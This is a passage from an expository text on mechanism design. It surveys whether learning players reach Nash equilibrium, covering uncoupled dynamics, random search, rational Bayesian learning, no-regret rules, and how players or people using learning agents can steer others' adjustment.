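The approaches differ in what they require of the designer and in the goals they can achieve.

| Approach | Designer must know | Goals it can achieve | Adjustment it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random better replies (Cabrales and Serrano) | all possible states, and a punishment for each player | any quasimonotonic rule with no worst alternative, for three or more players | random changes that never make the player worse off |
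| Groves-Ledyard mechanism with a large penalty | an upper limit on how fast the value of another unit falls | an efficient amount of a public good, though some people may lose | best replies to recent rounds |
| Contractive mechanisms (Healy and Mathevet) | upper and lower limits on how fast that value falls | Lindahl or Walrasian allocations | best replies to recent rounds |
| Congestion prices (Sandholm) | how each person's choice affects the others | efficient use of shared facilities | gradual improvements |

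Random better replies can achieve the widest range of goals, including many in voting, where the designer may be unable to use payments. But they help least when players don't know the state, because those players may have to find it by chance. The other approaches let people respond to a total, a price or a neighbour's request, so nobody has to describe anyone else's preferences. In the park example with g at 10, ten rounds shrink the gap between the park's size and the efficient size to about 0.03% of its initial value.

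## How far learning leads to equilibrium in general

Large penalties and congestion tolls make adjustment converge in particular games. If players had a way of learning that reached equilibrium in every game, a designer would not need such devices and could choose a mechanism for its equilibria, leaving the players to find them. Some ways of learning come close to this, but they rely on random search or very unusual beliefs, and they can take an extremely long time.

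### Why no smooth rule works for every game

Write xᵢ for player i's current strategy, which may be a number or the probability of making some choice. Write x for everyone's strategies together and uᵢ for player i's payoff function. If players adjust continuously, a general rule has the form

rate of change of xᵢ = Fᵢ(x; u₁, …, uₙ).

The rule is uncoupled if it has the simpler form

rate of change of xᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

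Without this restriction the problem would be trivial, because players could use one another's payoffs to calculate the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule of this kind reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. They assume that the rule is smooth and that small distances from equilibrium shrink at a steady proportional rate. Most earlier results of this type assumed that players try to improve their payoffs, but this theorem, like Jordan's on Walrasian allocations, lets players move in any direction for any reason.

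One version of the proof uses a game that Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i gets aᵢ for choosing heads when the next player chooses tails, 1 for choosing tails when the next player chooses heads, and 0 if their choices match.

If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose heads with probability ½. If a₃ is 1.5 instead, player 3 is willing to randomise only if player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.6, since 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The equilibrium probabilities become 0.6, ½ and ½, so the change in player 3's payoffs changes only player 1's equilibrium behaviour.

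Suppose an uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in both games. In the second game, player 1 must stay at 0.6 when the others are at ½. Player 1 has the same payoffs in the first game and so must stay at 0.6 there too, although the equilibrium probability is ½. The same argument applies to every other probability close to ½ and to the other two players. So if only one player is slightly away from ½ in the first game, that player never moves back.

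This is incompatible with convergence. Imagine a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium. If every path leads to the equilibrium at a steady rate, the cloud's volume must shrink. Close to equilibrium, the volume changes at the proportional rate

∂F₁/∂x₁ + ∂F₂/∂x₂ + ∂F₃/∂x₃ = 0 + 0 + 0,

so it doesn't shrink. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), which restates the proof, describes the equilibrium as controlled by a hidden parameter. For player 1, that parameter is a₃.

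Learning can also fail to reach equilibrium in games whose only equilibrium is not random, which may worry a designer more. In an example from Hart and Mas-Colell, two players each choose a point on a disc. Near the centre, each wants to be in the same direction as the other but twice as far out. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre, and it is strict, but no uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game close to this one.

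The theorem also shows the limits of Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result, in which rational players are in equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and what the others will do. Uncoupled players have this information at every moment. As Hart and Mas-Colell point out, it is enough for players to be in equilibrium but not enough for them to reach one.

Players can sometimes get to equilibrium more successfully if they also respond to trends. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares two four-player games with the same payoff matrices. In ordinary replicator dynamics, choices that earn more than average become more common. A version in which players anticipate changes can reach the equilibrium in the first game but not in the second. In the first game, play near the equilibrium moves in spirals, which anticipation can damp. In the second, play can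 move straight away from the equilibrium, and players who anticipate that movement reinforce it.

### Searching at random

Players could instead try messages at random until they reach an equilibrium, and then stop. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each knows only whether their own message is a best reply, not whether anyone else's is.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, found that the answer depends on how much the players remember. They begin with players who respond only to the last round, and use this game:

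| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium without randomising is for both players to choose C. In every cell, at least one player is playing a best reply. That player has to keep the same action, because the other player might have payoffs that make this cell the only equilibrium. So if neither player is choosing C, only one of them can switch to it in the next round. If one of them is choosing C, the other is playing a best reply and will not move. The players can therefore never reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

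Remembering one more round solves the problem. Each player follows two instructions:

1. If everyone sent the same messages in the last two rounds, and yours was a best reply, send it again.
2. Otherwise, choose any message at random.

When the players repeat a combination of messages, each checks whether their own message is a best reply. If the combination is not an equilibrium, at least one player is not playing a best reply and starts choosing at random, which soon restarts the search. If it is an equilibrium, everyone keeps playing it forever. From any starting point, the players have some chance of reaching a repeated equilibrium within three rounds, so they eventually reach one with probability one. This works in every game that has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

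When every equilibrium requires players to randomize, they need a longer memory and can only get close to equilibrium. If they recall a fixed number of past rounds, the long-run frequencies of their choices can converge to an approximate equilibrium, but the probabilities they use in each round cannot. Those probabilities can converge too if players also keep a limited amount of information about older rounds.

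The search can take a very long time. Suppose five players have ten messages each, and only one of the 100,000 combinations is an equilibrium. The players have to choose that combination twice in a row by chance, which takes about ten billion rounds on average. By comparison, the five neighbours in the park example, with a penalty of 10, were very close to equilibrium after ten rounds.

Random search may also stop at the wrong equilibrium. In the simplest committee mechanism, the members name the state and lose their budget if they disagree. Members who search randomly are as likely to settle on the false state as on the true one.

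### Regret testing

The players in that search have to watch one another. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, describe a rule for two-player games in which players don't even need to know that they have an opponent. Each player does the following:

1. The player has a hat full of tickets, each naming a choice. In every round, the player draws a ticket, makes that choice and puts the ticket back.
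2. Now and then, the telephone rings. During a call, the player is distracted and makes a choice completely at random.
3. At the end of a "day" of many rounds, the player works out the average payoff from using the hat, and the average payoff from each choice during calls.
4. If some choice did better during calls than the hat did, by more than a fixed tolerance, the player takes a new hat. Every possible hat has some chance of being the new one. Otherwise, the player keeps the old hat.

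The calls are small experiments for estimating what the player would have earned by making the same choice all day. The player's *regret* is the difference between that amount and what the player earned using the hat.

In the heads-or-tails game, Rowena wins if the choices match and Colin wins if they don't. Suppose 80% of Rowena's tickets say heads, while Colin's are evenly split. Rowena wins half the time whatever she does, so she has little regret and keeps her hat. Colin also wins half the time, but discovers during calls that tails wins 80% of the time, so he changes his hat. His new one will probably give Rowena a reason to change hers. They keep changing until both hats are close to evenly split, and then neither has much reason to change.

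Foster and Young prove that in any given two-player game with finitely many choices, suitable settings of the learning rule keep the players near equilibrium most of the time. For any small ε, the settings can be chosen so that, once enough time has passed, the probability is at least 1 − ε that neither player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players don't know when they are near equilibrium, and a run of bad luck can make them leave, but they typically stay much longer than they took to get there. Germano and Lugosi modify the rule so that players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one, even though each player still uses only their own past payoffs.

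The bounds in Foster and Young's proof require more than 600 quadrillion rounds per day in the heads-or-tails game when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1. Much shorter days may work in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

These rules show that players can find an equilibrium without learning anyone else's preferences, but they are weak evidence that people will do so. Foster and Young themselves warn against reading regret testing as a literal model of behaviour. Hart and Mas-Colell attribute their positive results to exhaustive experimentation, and show that a little good sense can easily prevent it. In Jordan's three-player game, for example, each player has only two choices, so players who refuse to make the currently worst choice always make the best reply, and best replies never settle at the equilibrium.

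People using a mechanism also have to live with the outcome of every experiment. Neighbours who searched at random would get parks of random sizes for years, and would probably start looking for a better strategy than following the rule.

### Rational players with beliefs about one another

The opposite approach is to assume that players are highly sophisticated. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and start with beliefs about the strategies the others will use throughout the game. The players update these beliefs as they observe play, and always do what is best given their beliefs, taking future rounds into account. If their beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, they eventually predict one another accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

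The beliefs are compatible if they never rule out anything that could really happen. A *grain of truth* is enough, meaning that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies.

A small probability is enough because it limits the number of rounds in which a player can predict badly. Suppose Colin will choose heads in every round, and Rowena initially gives this strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000. She must then give any run of heads a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. If she thought heads no more likely than tails in ten of the rounds, she would give the run a probability of at most (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which is too low. So she can think this in at most nine rounds, however long they play.

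No player needs to know another's preferences, so this seems to provide the justification that the adjustment argument was meant to give, without assuming that players are short-sighted. But it is hard to find beliefs that contain a grain of truth for every player at once. Rowena's beliefs have to allow for Colin's strategy, which is his best response to his own beliefs, and those beliefs have to allow for her strategy.

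Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a simple case where this is possible. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better in a single round but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. The best response to such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some point on. But if they also think the other might play tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last choice, their best responses are no longer among the strategies they consider possible.

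### Objections to rational learning

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs are diverse in a certain sense will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not use.

The heads-or-tails game shows how beliefs can fail in this way. Suppose Rowena and Colin each have a long list of definite patterns that they think the other might follow. If Colin's pattern is on Rowena's list, she will learn to predict it and then win every round. If hers is on his list, he will do the same. They can't both win every round, so at least one must be doing something that isn't on the other's list. Making the lists longer doesn't help, because the best responses then become more complicated too.

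Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn the optimal strategies on their lists, not every strategy. This weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players want to match one another's choices.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001, which applies directly to players who don't know one another's preferences. Young's *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (2007) gives a version in which nature draws every payoff from a continuous range before play begins. Players know their own payoffs but cannot base their forecasts on the other players' payoffs. If they are perfectly rational, then with positive probability at least one of them never learns to predict the others and their behaviour never converges to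 an equilibrium of the repeated game.

The heads-or-tails game is again the difficult case. A rational player randomises only when both choices are worth exactly the same. If chance has altered the payoffs even slightly, an exact tie has probability zero, so Rowena and Colin will both make definite choices. An opponent who learns to predict either player's choices can then exploit that player, and Rowena and Colin can't both predict correctly.

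The theorem depends on players optimising exactly. Young thinks this assumption matters less than the players' ignorance of one another's payoffs, because that ignorance is real, whereas hardly anyone optimises exactly. He describes another rule for players who only nearly optimise. Each player guesses the probabilities of the opponent's actions, responds to that guess, and occasionally compares it with what the opponent has done. If the two differ too much, the player guesses again at random. The players' strategies can then get close to equilibrium in any finite game, but once again only because the players search at random.

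### Beliefs that contain themselves

Leike and colleagues constructed a much larger set of strategies with a grain of truth. It includes every strategy a computer program could carry out, as well as best responses to beliefs about strategies in the set. Their players are programs that may need to predict other programs, which may in turn be predicting them.

Such predictions can lead to paradox. A program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the other one. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. It must answer correctly when a program is more likely to produce one output than the other, but may answer at random when the two are equally likely. In this example, it answers 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the program also outputs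 each with equal probability, and the answer is consistent.

The players in this work may not know what game they are playing. Bayesian players who always do what currently looks best may then never learn enough, because they avoid experiments that seem dangerous. Leike and colleagues instead have the players use *Thompson sampling*. Each player picks one possible description of the world at random, with probabilities given by their current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true before picking again. If all the players do this, each one's strategy gets closer and closer to a best response to the others'.

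This left open Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the rules of a repeated game and do what is best given their beliefs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solved it by constructing a single belief that gives some weight to every strategy in the set and whose best response is also in the set. Players who start with this belief about one another eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the heads-or-tails game, these players end up choosing each side about half the time if they care very little about the future.

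The construction avoids Nachbar's result because many of its strategies are random in ways that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate. It avoids Foster and Young's result because payoffs cannot vary over a continuous range and the oracle can adjust players' beliefs until two choices have exactly equal value.

This proves that mutually consistent beliefs can exist for a very wide range of strategies. But all the players must consult the same oracle, which no ordinary program can compute. A program can only approach the oracle's answers, with no way to tell how close it has come. Wyeth and colleagues call the idea that people might have such beliefs "at least distantly plausible". For players in an actual mechanism, sharing an oracle is a strong assumption about how their expectations fit together, much like the assumptions that the adjustment argument was supposed to replace.

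### Equilibrium of the repeated game

Even where rational learning succeeds, it leads to an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may be quite different from an equilibrium of the mechanism played once. For example, players can cooperate forever in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any combination of payoffs in a repeated game, as long as each gets at least what they could guarantee themselves.

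This is a serious weakness for a designer. Suppose two buyers with fixed values of 80 and 60 bid for one item every week. In a single auction, competition would push the price to about 60, so the first buyer would gain 20 and the second nothing. If they instead take turns winning at a price close to zero, they gain about 40 and 30 per week on average. Each can hold the other to this arrangement by threatening to bid competitively after any breach. The arrangement is an equilibrium if the buyers are patient, and rational learners might settle on it. A designer who chose the auction for its one-shot equilibrium would have predicted a price of about 60.

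The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if players care only about the present, but such players have less reason to form elaborate beliefs about the future.

### How long it must take

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem shows that players will eventually come close to equilibrium, but it gives no bound on how long this takes. Computer scientists have found that in some games it must take a very long time, whatever uncoupled rule the players follow.

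Their argument treats learning as a problem of communication. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, each player starts with private knowledge of their own payoffs and acts in each round based on those payoffs and what has happened so far. Players can learn about others' payoffs only from the choices they see. If finding an equilibrium requires a lot of information from everyone, and each round reveals only a little, the players will need many rounds, no matter how clever they are or how fast they can calculate.

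Researchers already knew how this applied to exact equilibria and to equilibria without randomising. Most of the rules that work, including regret testing, aim only for an approximate equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that approximate equilibria are not much easier to reach. For some fixed level of accuracy, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even if each has only two choices. With two players, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as some power of the number of choices.

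These are worst cases, in which payoffs can follow any pattern. With 30 players and two choices each, a complete list of one player's payoffs has more than a billion entries. In the park example, a single number describes each player's preferences, so players have far less to communicate.

An equilibrium can also be hard to reach because it is hard to compute. Linear programming finds one quickly when two players have exactly opposed interests, but there is strong evidence that no method is quick for every game, even when all the payoffs are known. It would be odd to expect a group of people to do better by trial and error.

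### What players can achieve without regret

Players can achieve something weaker with much simpler rules. Young describes *regret matching*, which Hart and Mas-Colell proposed in 2000. Before each round, a player calculates their regret for each option, which is how much more they would have earned on average by choosing it in every past round. They then choose among the options with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to the regrets. Suppose a player has averaged 2 but would have averaged 3 with A and 2.5 with B. The regrets are 1 and 0.5, so the player chooses A with probability ⅔ and B with ⅓. If no option has positive regret, the player chooses at random.

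Whatever the others do, this is a no-regret algorithm like those that Ahunbay and Bichler studied in auctions. If everyone follows it, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. In a mechanism, let φ(m) be the share of rounds in which players send the combination of messages m. These shares are a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every message m′ᵢ,

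Σ φ(m) uᵢ(g(m)) ≥ Σ φ(m) uᵢ(g(m′ᵢ, m₋ᵢ)),

where both sums run over all combinations m. The left side is what player i earns on average. The right side is what they would have earned by always sending m′ᵢ while the others carried on as before. If players choose independently of one another, this is the same as Nash equilibrium. But they may fall into patterns together, and then it can be very different.

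Consider rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 4, the loser gets nothing and both get 3 for a tie. Suppose both players choose rock, then paper, then scissors, and keep repeating this cycle. Each gets 3 in every round. A player who had always chosen rock would have tied, lost and won in turn, for an average of (3 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2⅓, and the same is true of paper and scissors. Neither player has any regret, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet in every round, either player could have got 4 by making a different choice.

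In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose independently at random. They tie only a third of the time and earn 2⅓ on average. A designer who predicted Nash equilibrium would therefore be wrong about how often the players tie and how much they earn.

In a *correlated equilibrium*, players would have no reason to change even after learning what they were supposed to choose next. The pattern above fails this stricter test, because a player who is about to choose rock can infer that the other will choose rock too. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria, and find it striking that players can reach this coordinated outcome but not Nash equilibrium, which involves no coordination. They suggest that there must be coordination either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

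### A designer can choose the game

The impossibility results concern rules that must work in every game, but a designer has some control over which game people play. Hart and Mas-Colell list several families of games in which uncoupled rules reach Nash equilibrium, including two-player games with exactly opposed interests, two-player games with a potential function, and games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding dominated choices.

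With Maskin's two states, the energy mechanism belongs to the last group. Suppose Alice and Bob are both present-minded, value the four ranks at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and use the mechanism repeatedly without knowing each other's ranking. Bob always gets at least 1 less from Right than he would from Left, so his regret will keep growing unless he almost stops sending Right. Once he does, Alice gets 2 from Top and 0 from Bottom, so she has to send Top nearly all the time to avoid regret. The outcome is oil in almost every round, as the authority wanted. If both are future-minded, the same reasoning leads to gas.

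The guarantee disappears if their rankings can vary independently, even with the same mechanism, because this adds a game with two Nash equilibria. In that game, Alice is present-minded and Bob is future-minded, and players without regret could settle on either equilibrium or keep switching between them.

A designer relying on learning must therefore consider the mechanism together with all the preferences players might have. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that restricting the family of games can give players information about one another's payoffs. For example, in a game with exactly opposed interests, players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's.

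## Players who try to steer the adjustment

In the adjustment argument, each player treats the others' last messages as fixed, even though the others will respond to whatever that player does next. Dasgupta and colleagues object that this is naive, because a player who understood the process could send messages that are not best replies in order to influence which messages the others settle on.

### A neighbour who understates the value of the park

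In the park example with five neighbours, the penalty g is 10, and honest replies lead to a park of 5 units. The neighbour with a = 4 pays an equal share of the cost and would prefer a park of 3 units. Suppose this neighbour replies in every round as if their a were some lower number b, while the others reply honestly.

The messages then move exactly as they would in a group of honest neighbours whose values were b, 5, 6, 7 and 8. They still settle, and adding up the five conditions for a best reply gives

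(b + 26) − 5y − 5 = 0, so y = (b + 21)/5.

If b is 7/3, the park settles at 4.67 units. The table compares what the neighbour gets in the two cases, using their true a of 4 to calculate the benefit.

| | Replies honestly | Replies as if a = 7/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Own message | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average of the other messages | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Size of the park | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Benefit, 4y − y²/2 | 7.50 | 7.78 |
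| Equal share of the cost | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Penalty for differing from the others | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Refund | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **Payoff** | **2.33** | **2.50** |

The neighbour pays a larger penalty but gains more from the smaller park. To see that 7/3 is the best false value, write d for the understatement, 4 − b. The park shrinks by d/5, and the payoff works out as

7/3 + d/5 − 3d²/50,

which is largest at d = 5/3. The other four lose 0.44 between them, so the group as a whole is 0.28 worse off.

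If all five steer, each choosing the best false value given the others', they reply as if their values were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The exaggerations cancel out and the park returns to 5 units, but the penalties are larger. The neighbour with a = 4 gets 1.83, less than if everyone had been honest. The return to the efficient size depends on the simple benefits in this example, so a designer could not count on it elsewhere.

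### Generalised Stackelberg equilibrium

Dasgupta and colleagues call a player's beliefs about how the others will respond a *conjecture*. A player who behaves as the adjustment argument assumes has the conjecture that nobody will respond. In a *generalised Stackelberg conjecture*, the others' messages depend on the player's own message and on the others' types, but not on the messages currently in use. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a firm that moves first and anticipates its rival's reply.

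Write cᵢ(mᵢ, t₋ᵢ) for the messages that player i expects from the others after sending mᵢ, when their types are t₋ᵢ. The messages m* are a *joint generalised Stackelberg equilibrium* if two conditions hold for every player i:

1. uᵢ(g(m*)) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, cᵢ(mᵢ, t₋ᵢ))) for every message mᵢ.
2. m*₋ᵢ = cᵢ(m*ᵢ, t₋ᵢ).

Condition 1 means that no player can gain by steering, given how they expect the others to respond. Condition 2 means that their expectations at m* are correct.

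In the simplest case, each player expects the others to settle into a Nash equilibrium among themselves. The messages m* must then be a Nash equilibrium for the whole group that no player could improve on by steering the others. The park has no such equilibrium when g is 10, because somebody could gain by steering the others away from its only Nash equilibrium. It does have one when g is 5, because every neighbour has a dominant strategy, so nobody's message would change in response to anyone else's.

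One might hope that this concept would lie between Nash equilibrium and dominant strategies, allowing for sophisticated players while still permitting more social choice rules. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that it does not. *A mechanism can implement a single-outcome rule in joint generalised Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if truth-telling can be made a dominant strategy for that rule.*

To prove this, suppose a mechanism implements the rule. For each state t, pick one of the mechanism's equilibria, m*(t). Then build a new mechanism in which players report only their types and get the outcome h(t) = g(m*(t)) for the reported state t.

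Take a player i of type tᵢ, let the others report any types t₋ᵢ, and consider a false report t′ᵢ. Write t′ for the state (t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ). Condition 2 holds in state t′, so

cᵢ(m*ᵢ(t′), t₋ᵢ) = m*₋ᵢ(t′).

In the original mechanism, then, when the true state was t, player i could have sent m*ᵢ(t′) and expected the others to reply with m*₋ᵢ(t′), which would have given h(t′). By condition 1 in state t, this would not have been an improvement, so

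uᵢ(h(t)) ≥ uᵢ(h(t′)).

This is true whatever types the others report, so truth-telling is dominant in the new mechanism. Conversely, if truth-telling is dominant, each player can correctly expect the others to tell the truth no matter what that player does, so nobody can gain by steering the adjustment.

The proof works because the other players respond to a player's messages and cannot see the player's type. A player who consistently behaves like a different type therefore gets the outcome meant for that type. For example, the neighbour with a = 4 gets the park meant for a group in which that neighbour has a = 7/3.

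### What is left of the gain from Nash equilibrium

When the range of preferences was rich, Nash equilibrium already could implement no single-outcome rules beyond those that dominant strategies could. The new theorem doesn't assume a rich range, so it also rules out the few single-outcome rules that Nash equilibrium had added for narrower ranges, such as the three-player rule that no mechanism based on reports of players' own types could implement.

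The proof begins by picking one equilibrium in each state, so it also applies to rules that accept several outcomes, where Nash equilibrium had helped most. If a mechanism implements such a rule despite steering, there must be a way to choose one acceptable outcome in each state that makes truth-telling dominant. One such rule accepts an outcome unless some alternative is strictly better for everyone. With at least three possible outcomes and all strict rankings allowed, Satterthwaite's theorem implies that the outcome chosen under this rule must always be the same player's favorite. The designer is therefore no better off than with dominant strategies if everyone steers successfully.

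However, the theorem requires every player to steer and to predict correctly how the others would respond, even though those responses depend on types the player doesn't know.

### When everyone looks ahead

The steering neighbour takes advantage of four others who never look ahead. If all five look ahead, they are playing a repeated game with many equilibria and may settle on an outcome the designer did not intend, as the two buyers did when they took turns winning an auction.

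The outcome can even be one that none of the players likes. Suppose all five neighbours send 0 every year, so there is no park and everyone's payoff is zero. If anyone sends a different number, the other four each send 5 the following year. The neighbour with a = 8 has the most to gain from deviating, but would gain at most 2.72. The following year, the others' messages would make the park so large that this neighbour would lose about 120 even with a best reply. So nobody deviates unless they care almost nothing about next year, although all five would prefer the one-shot equilibrium. Carrying out the threat would hurt the punishers too, but patient players can make such threats credible by also punishing anyone who fails to carry them out.

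A designer can respond by changing the mechanism over time. In *Repeated Nash Implementation*, Mezzetti and Renou (2015) return to the buyer and seller who want to trade an item at its true value of 10 or 14. No mechanism can Nash implement this non-monotonic rule for a single trade, but one can if they trade twice and the second item's quality is independent of the first's. If the buyer reports low quality in the first trade, the seller can object and lock in a price of 11 for the second item. Honest play would bring her 12 on average for that item, so she has no reason to object unless she expects to be underpaid.

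Mezzetti and Renou find that any finite number of repetitions makes implementation easier than a single use. But if play goes on forever and the players are patient enough, the rule has to be efficient for them in a certain sense, because otherwise they would all gain by agreeing to behave as if the state were different. These results assume that the players observe the state in every period, so they do not apply when players know only their own preferences.

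### Does ignorance prevent steering?

Maskin and Sjostrom accept that a fully rational player would try to exploit the others' naivety, but suggest that this may be too difficult for a player who doesn't know the others' payoffs. They cite experiments by Vernon Smith in which uninformed players seemed more likely to reach equilibrium.

Ignorance offers little protection in the park example. The park always settles at one unit less than the average value of a, so once it has settled at 5, everyone can work out that the average is 6. A neighbour who knows the general form of the benefits needs nothing else to find their best false value, which for a = 4 is

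4 − (5/6)(6 − 4) = 7/3.

A neighbour who didn't know this could understate their value for a few years and see whether their payoff improved.

Whether steering is possible generally depends on what the player knows about how the others learn. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a player who tries to steer a no-regret learner without knowing the learner's payoffs. They prove that no method works against every such learner, even if the player knows that the learner's payoffs are one of two possibilities, because some learners can avoid revealing which. But the player can succeed against certain more predictable learners by working out their payoffs from their behaviour and then using those payoffs to steer them. The adjustment argument assumes very predictable players, who always give a best reply to the last round.

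Steering is harder when preferences keep changing. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a leader whose follower has a new type in each round. If the leader knows nothing about the possible types and sees only the follower's best replies, no method can guarantee that the leader will eventually do as well as with the best fixed strategy. But the adjustment argument needs preferences to stay fixed, so it cannot rely on changing preferences to protect against steering.

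### Large groups and impatient players

Another reply is that one person has little influence in a large group. This is true of the park if the penalty grows with the group. Suppose there are n neighbours, g is 2n, and one neighbour's a is 2 below the average. The most this neighbour can gain by steering is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.17 with five neighbours, about 0.01 with 100 and about 0.001 with 1,000. The effect on the size of the park is twice as large, which is still tiny in a big group.

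That makes steering hardly worth the effort, but Muench and Walker's argument showed that the same is true of honest best replies in a group of that size. A large population also does not always remove the motive to steer. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal-Experience*, adds one rational player to a large population of people who learn only from their own past encounters. Behaviour can spread by contagion as each person influences those they meet, so the rational player sometimes has reason to give up an immediate gain to start a change.

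Players may also care too little about the future to steer. Suppose the neighbours have settled at 5 units and the one with a = 4 starts replying as if a were 7/3. That neighbour's payoff falls from 2.33 to 2.18 in the first round, because the others haven't reacted yet. It then rises to 2.39 and 2.45, and by the third round the total gains exceed the initial loss. Steering is worthwhile if the neighbour values a payoff next round at least about 60% as much as the same payoff now. Few people discount next year's payoffs that heavily. If the players are only exchanging provisional messages before a single decision, they don't incur the early loss, so short-sightedness doesn't deter them from steering.

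A better defence of the assumption is that people may not realise they can influence one another, which only evidence about their behaviour can settle.

### Exploiting learning algorithms

Computer scientists have studied the same problem with algorithms in place of naive players. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, a player who knows the game can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to the *Stackelberg payoff* against any no-regret learner. The Stackelberg payoff is the most the player could get by committing to one strategy and letting the other respond. The player can sometimes do better than this against many standard algorithms, which mostly choose the action that would have earned the most so far. The game below is an example from Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), with one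 of its payoffs set to 0.1 and the steering player's payoff listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg payoff is 0, but the steering player can earn more by choosing Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The learner first settles on Left. After about 50 rounds of Down, Left's total falls below zero and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now be better, but its total still includes 500 losses from the first half. The steering player therefore earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round overall. A *no-swap-regret* learner, which also checks whether it should have replaced each of its choices with another, would soon switch to Middle. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the steering player cannot earn more than the Stackelberg payoff against such a learner.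 This limits steering but does not prevent it, because the Stackelberg payoff is often higher than the Nash payoff.

People can also steer the adjustment by giving false information to their own software. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example in which two firms let learning agents choose how much to produce. Each firm earns 1/36 if both report their costs honestly. If only one understates its costs, it can earn 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent cuts back. If both do this, each earns only 1/50. Kolumbus and Nisan also find in *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) that users have reason to misreport their values to their agents in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, even though bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. In first-price auctions, users do best by reporting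 honestly.

The best way to steer can be very hard to find. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a nearly optimal plan against a broad class of learners, even when the player knows all the payoffs and the learner's exact rule. In games with exactly opposed interests, a simple plan comes close to the best possible. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that random errors in the learner's information don't necessarily protect it in those games, though the gain per round shrinks towards zero. But a player can profit from steering without the best plan. The neighbour with a = 4, for example, gains from any understatement smaller than 10/3.

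## What experiments with repeated play found

To study whether people adjust as the argument assumes, economists have paid small groups to use the same mechanism many times. The experimenter decides what each player earns from every outcome, and so can calculate the Nash equilibrium exactly. Players usually see only their own payoffs.

Maskin and Sjostrom's evidence that uninformed players are more likely to reach the one-shot Nash equilibrium comes from experiments Vernon Smith published in 1979. Chen and Plott (1996) describe Smith's design in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*. Groups of five or eight used a simplified version of that mechanism, with the penalty g set at 1 and a budget that balanced only in equilibrium. Players earned money only if they all agreed, so most of their messages were provisional and did not affect their earnings. In pilot tests, Chen and Plott saw more cheap talk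 and manipulation under this procedure than when they paid players for every round.

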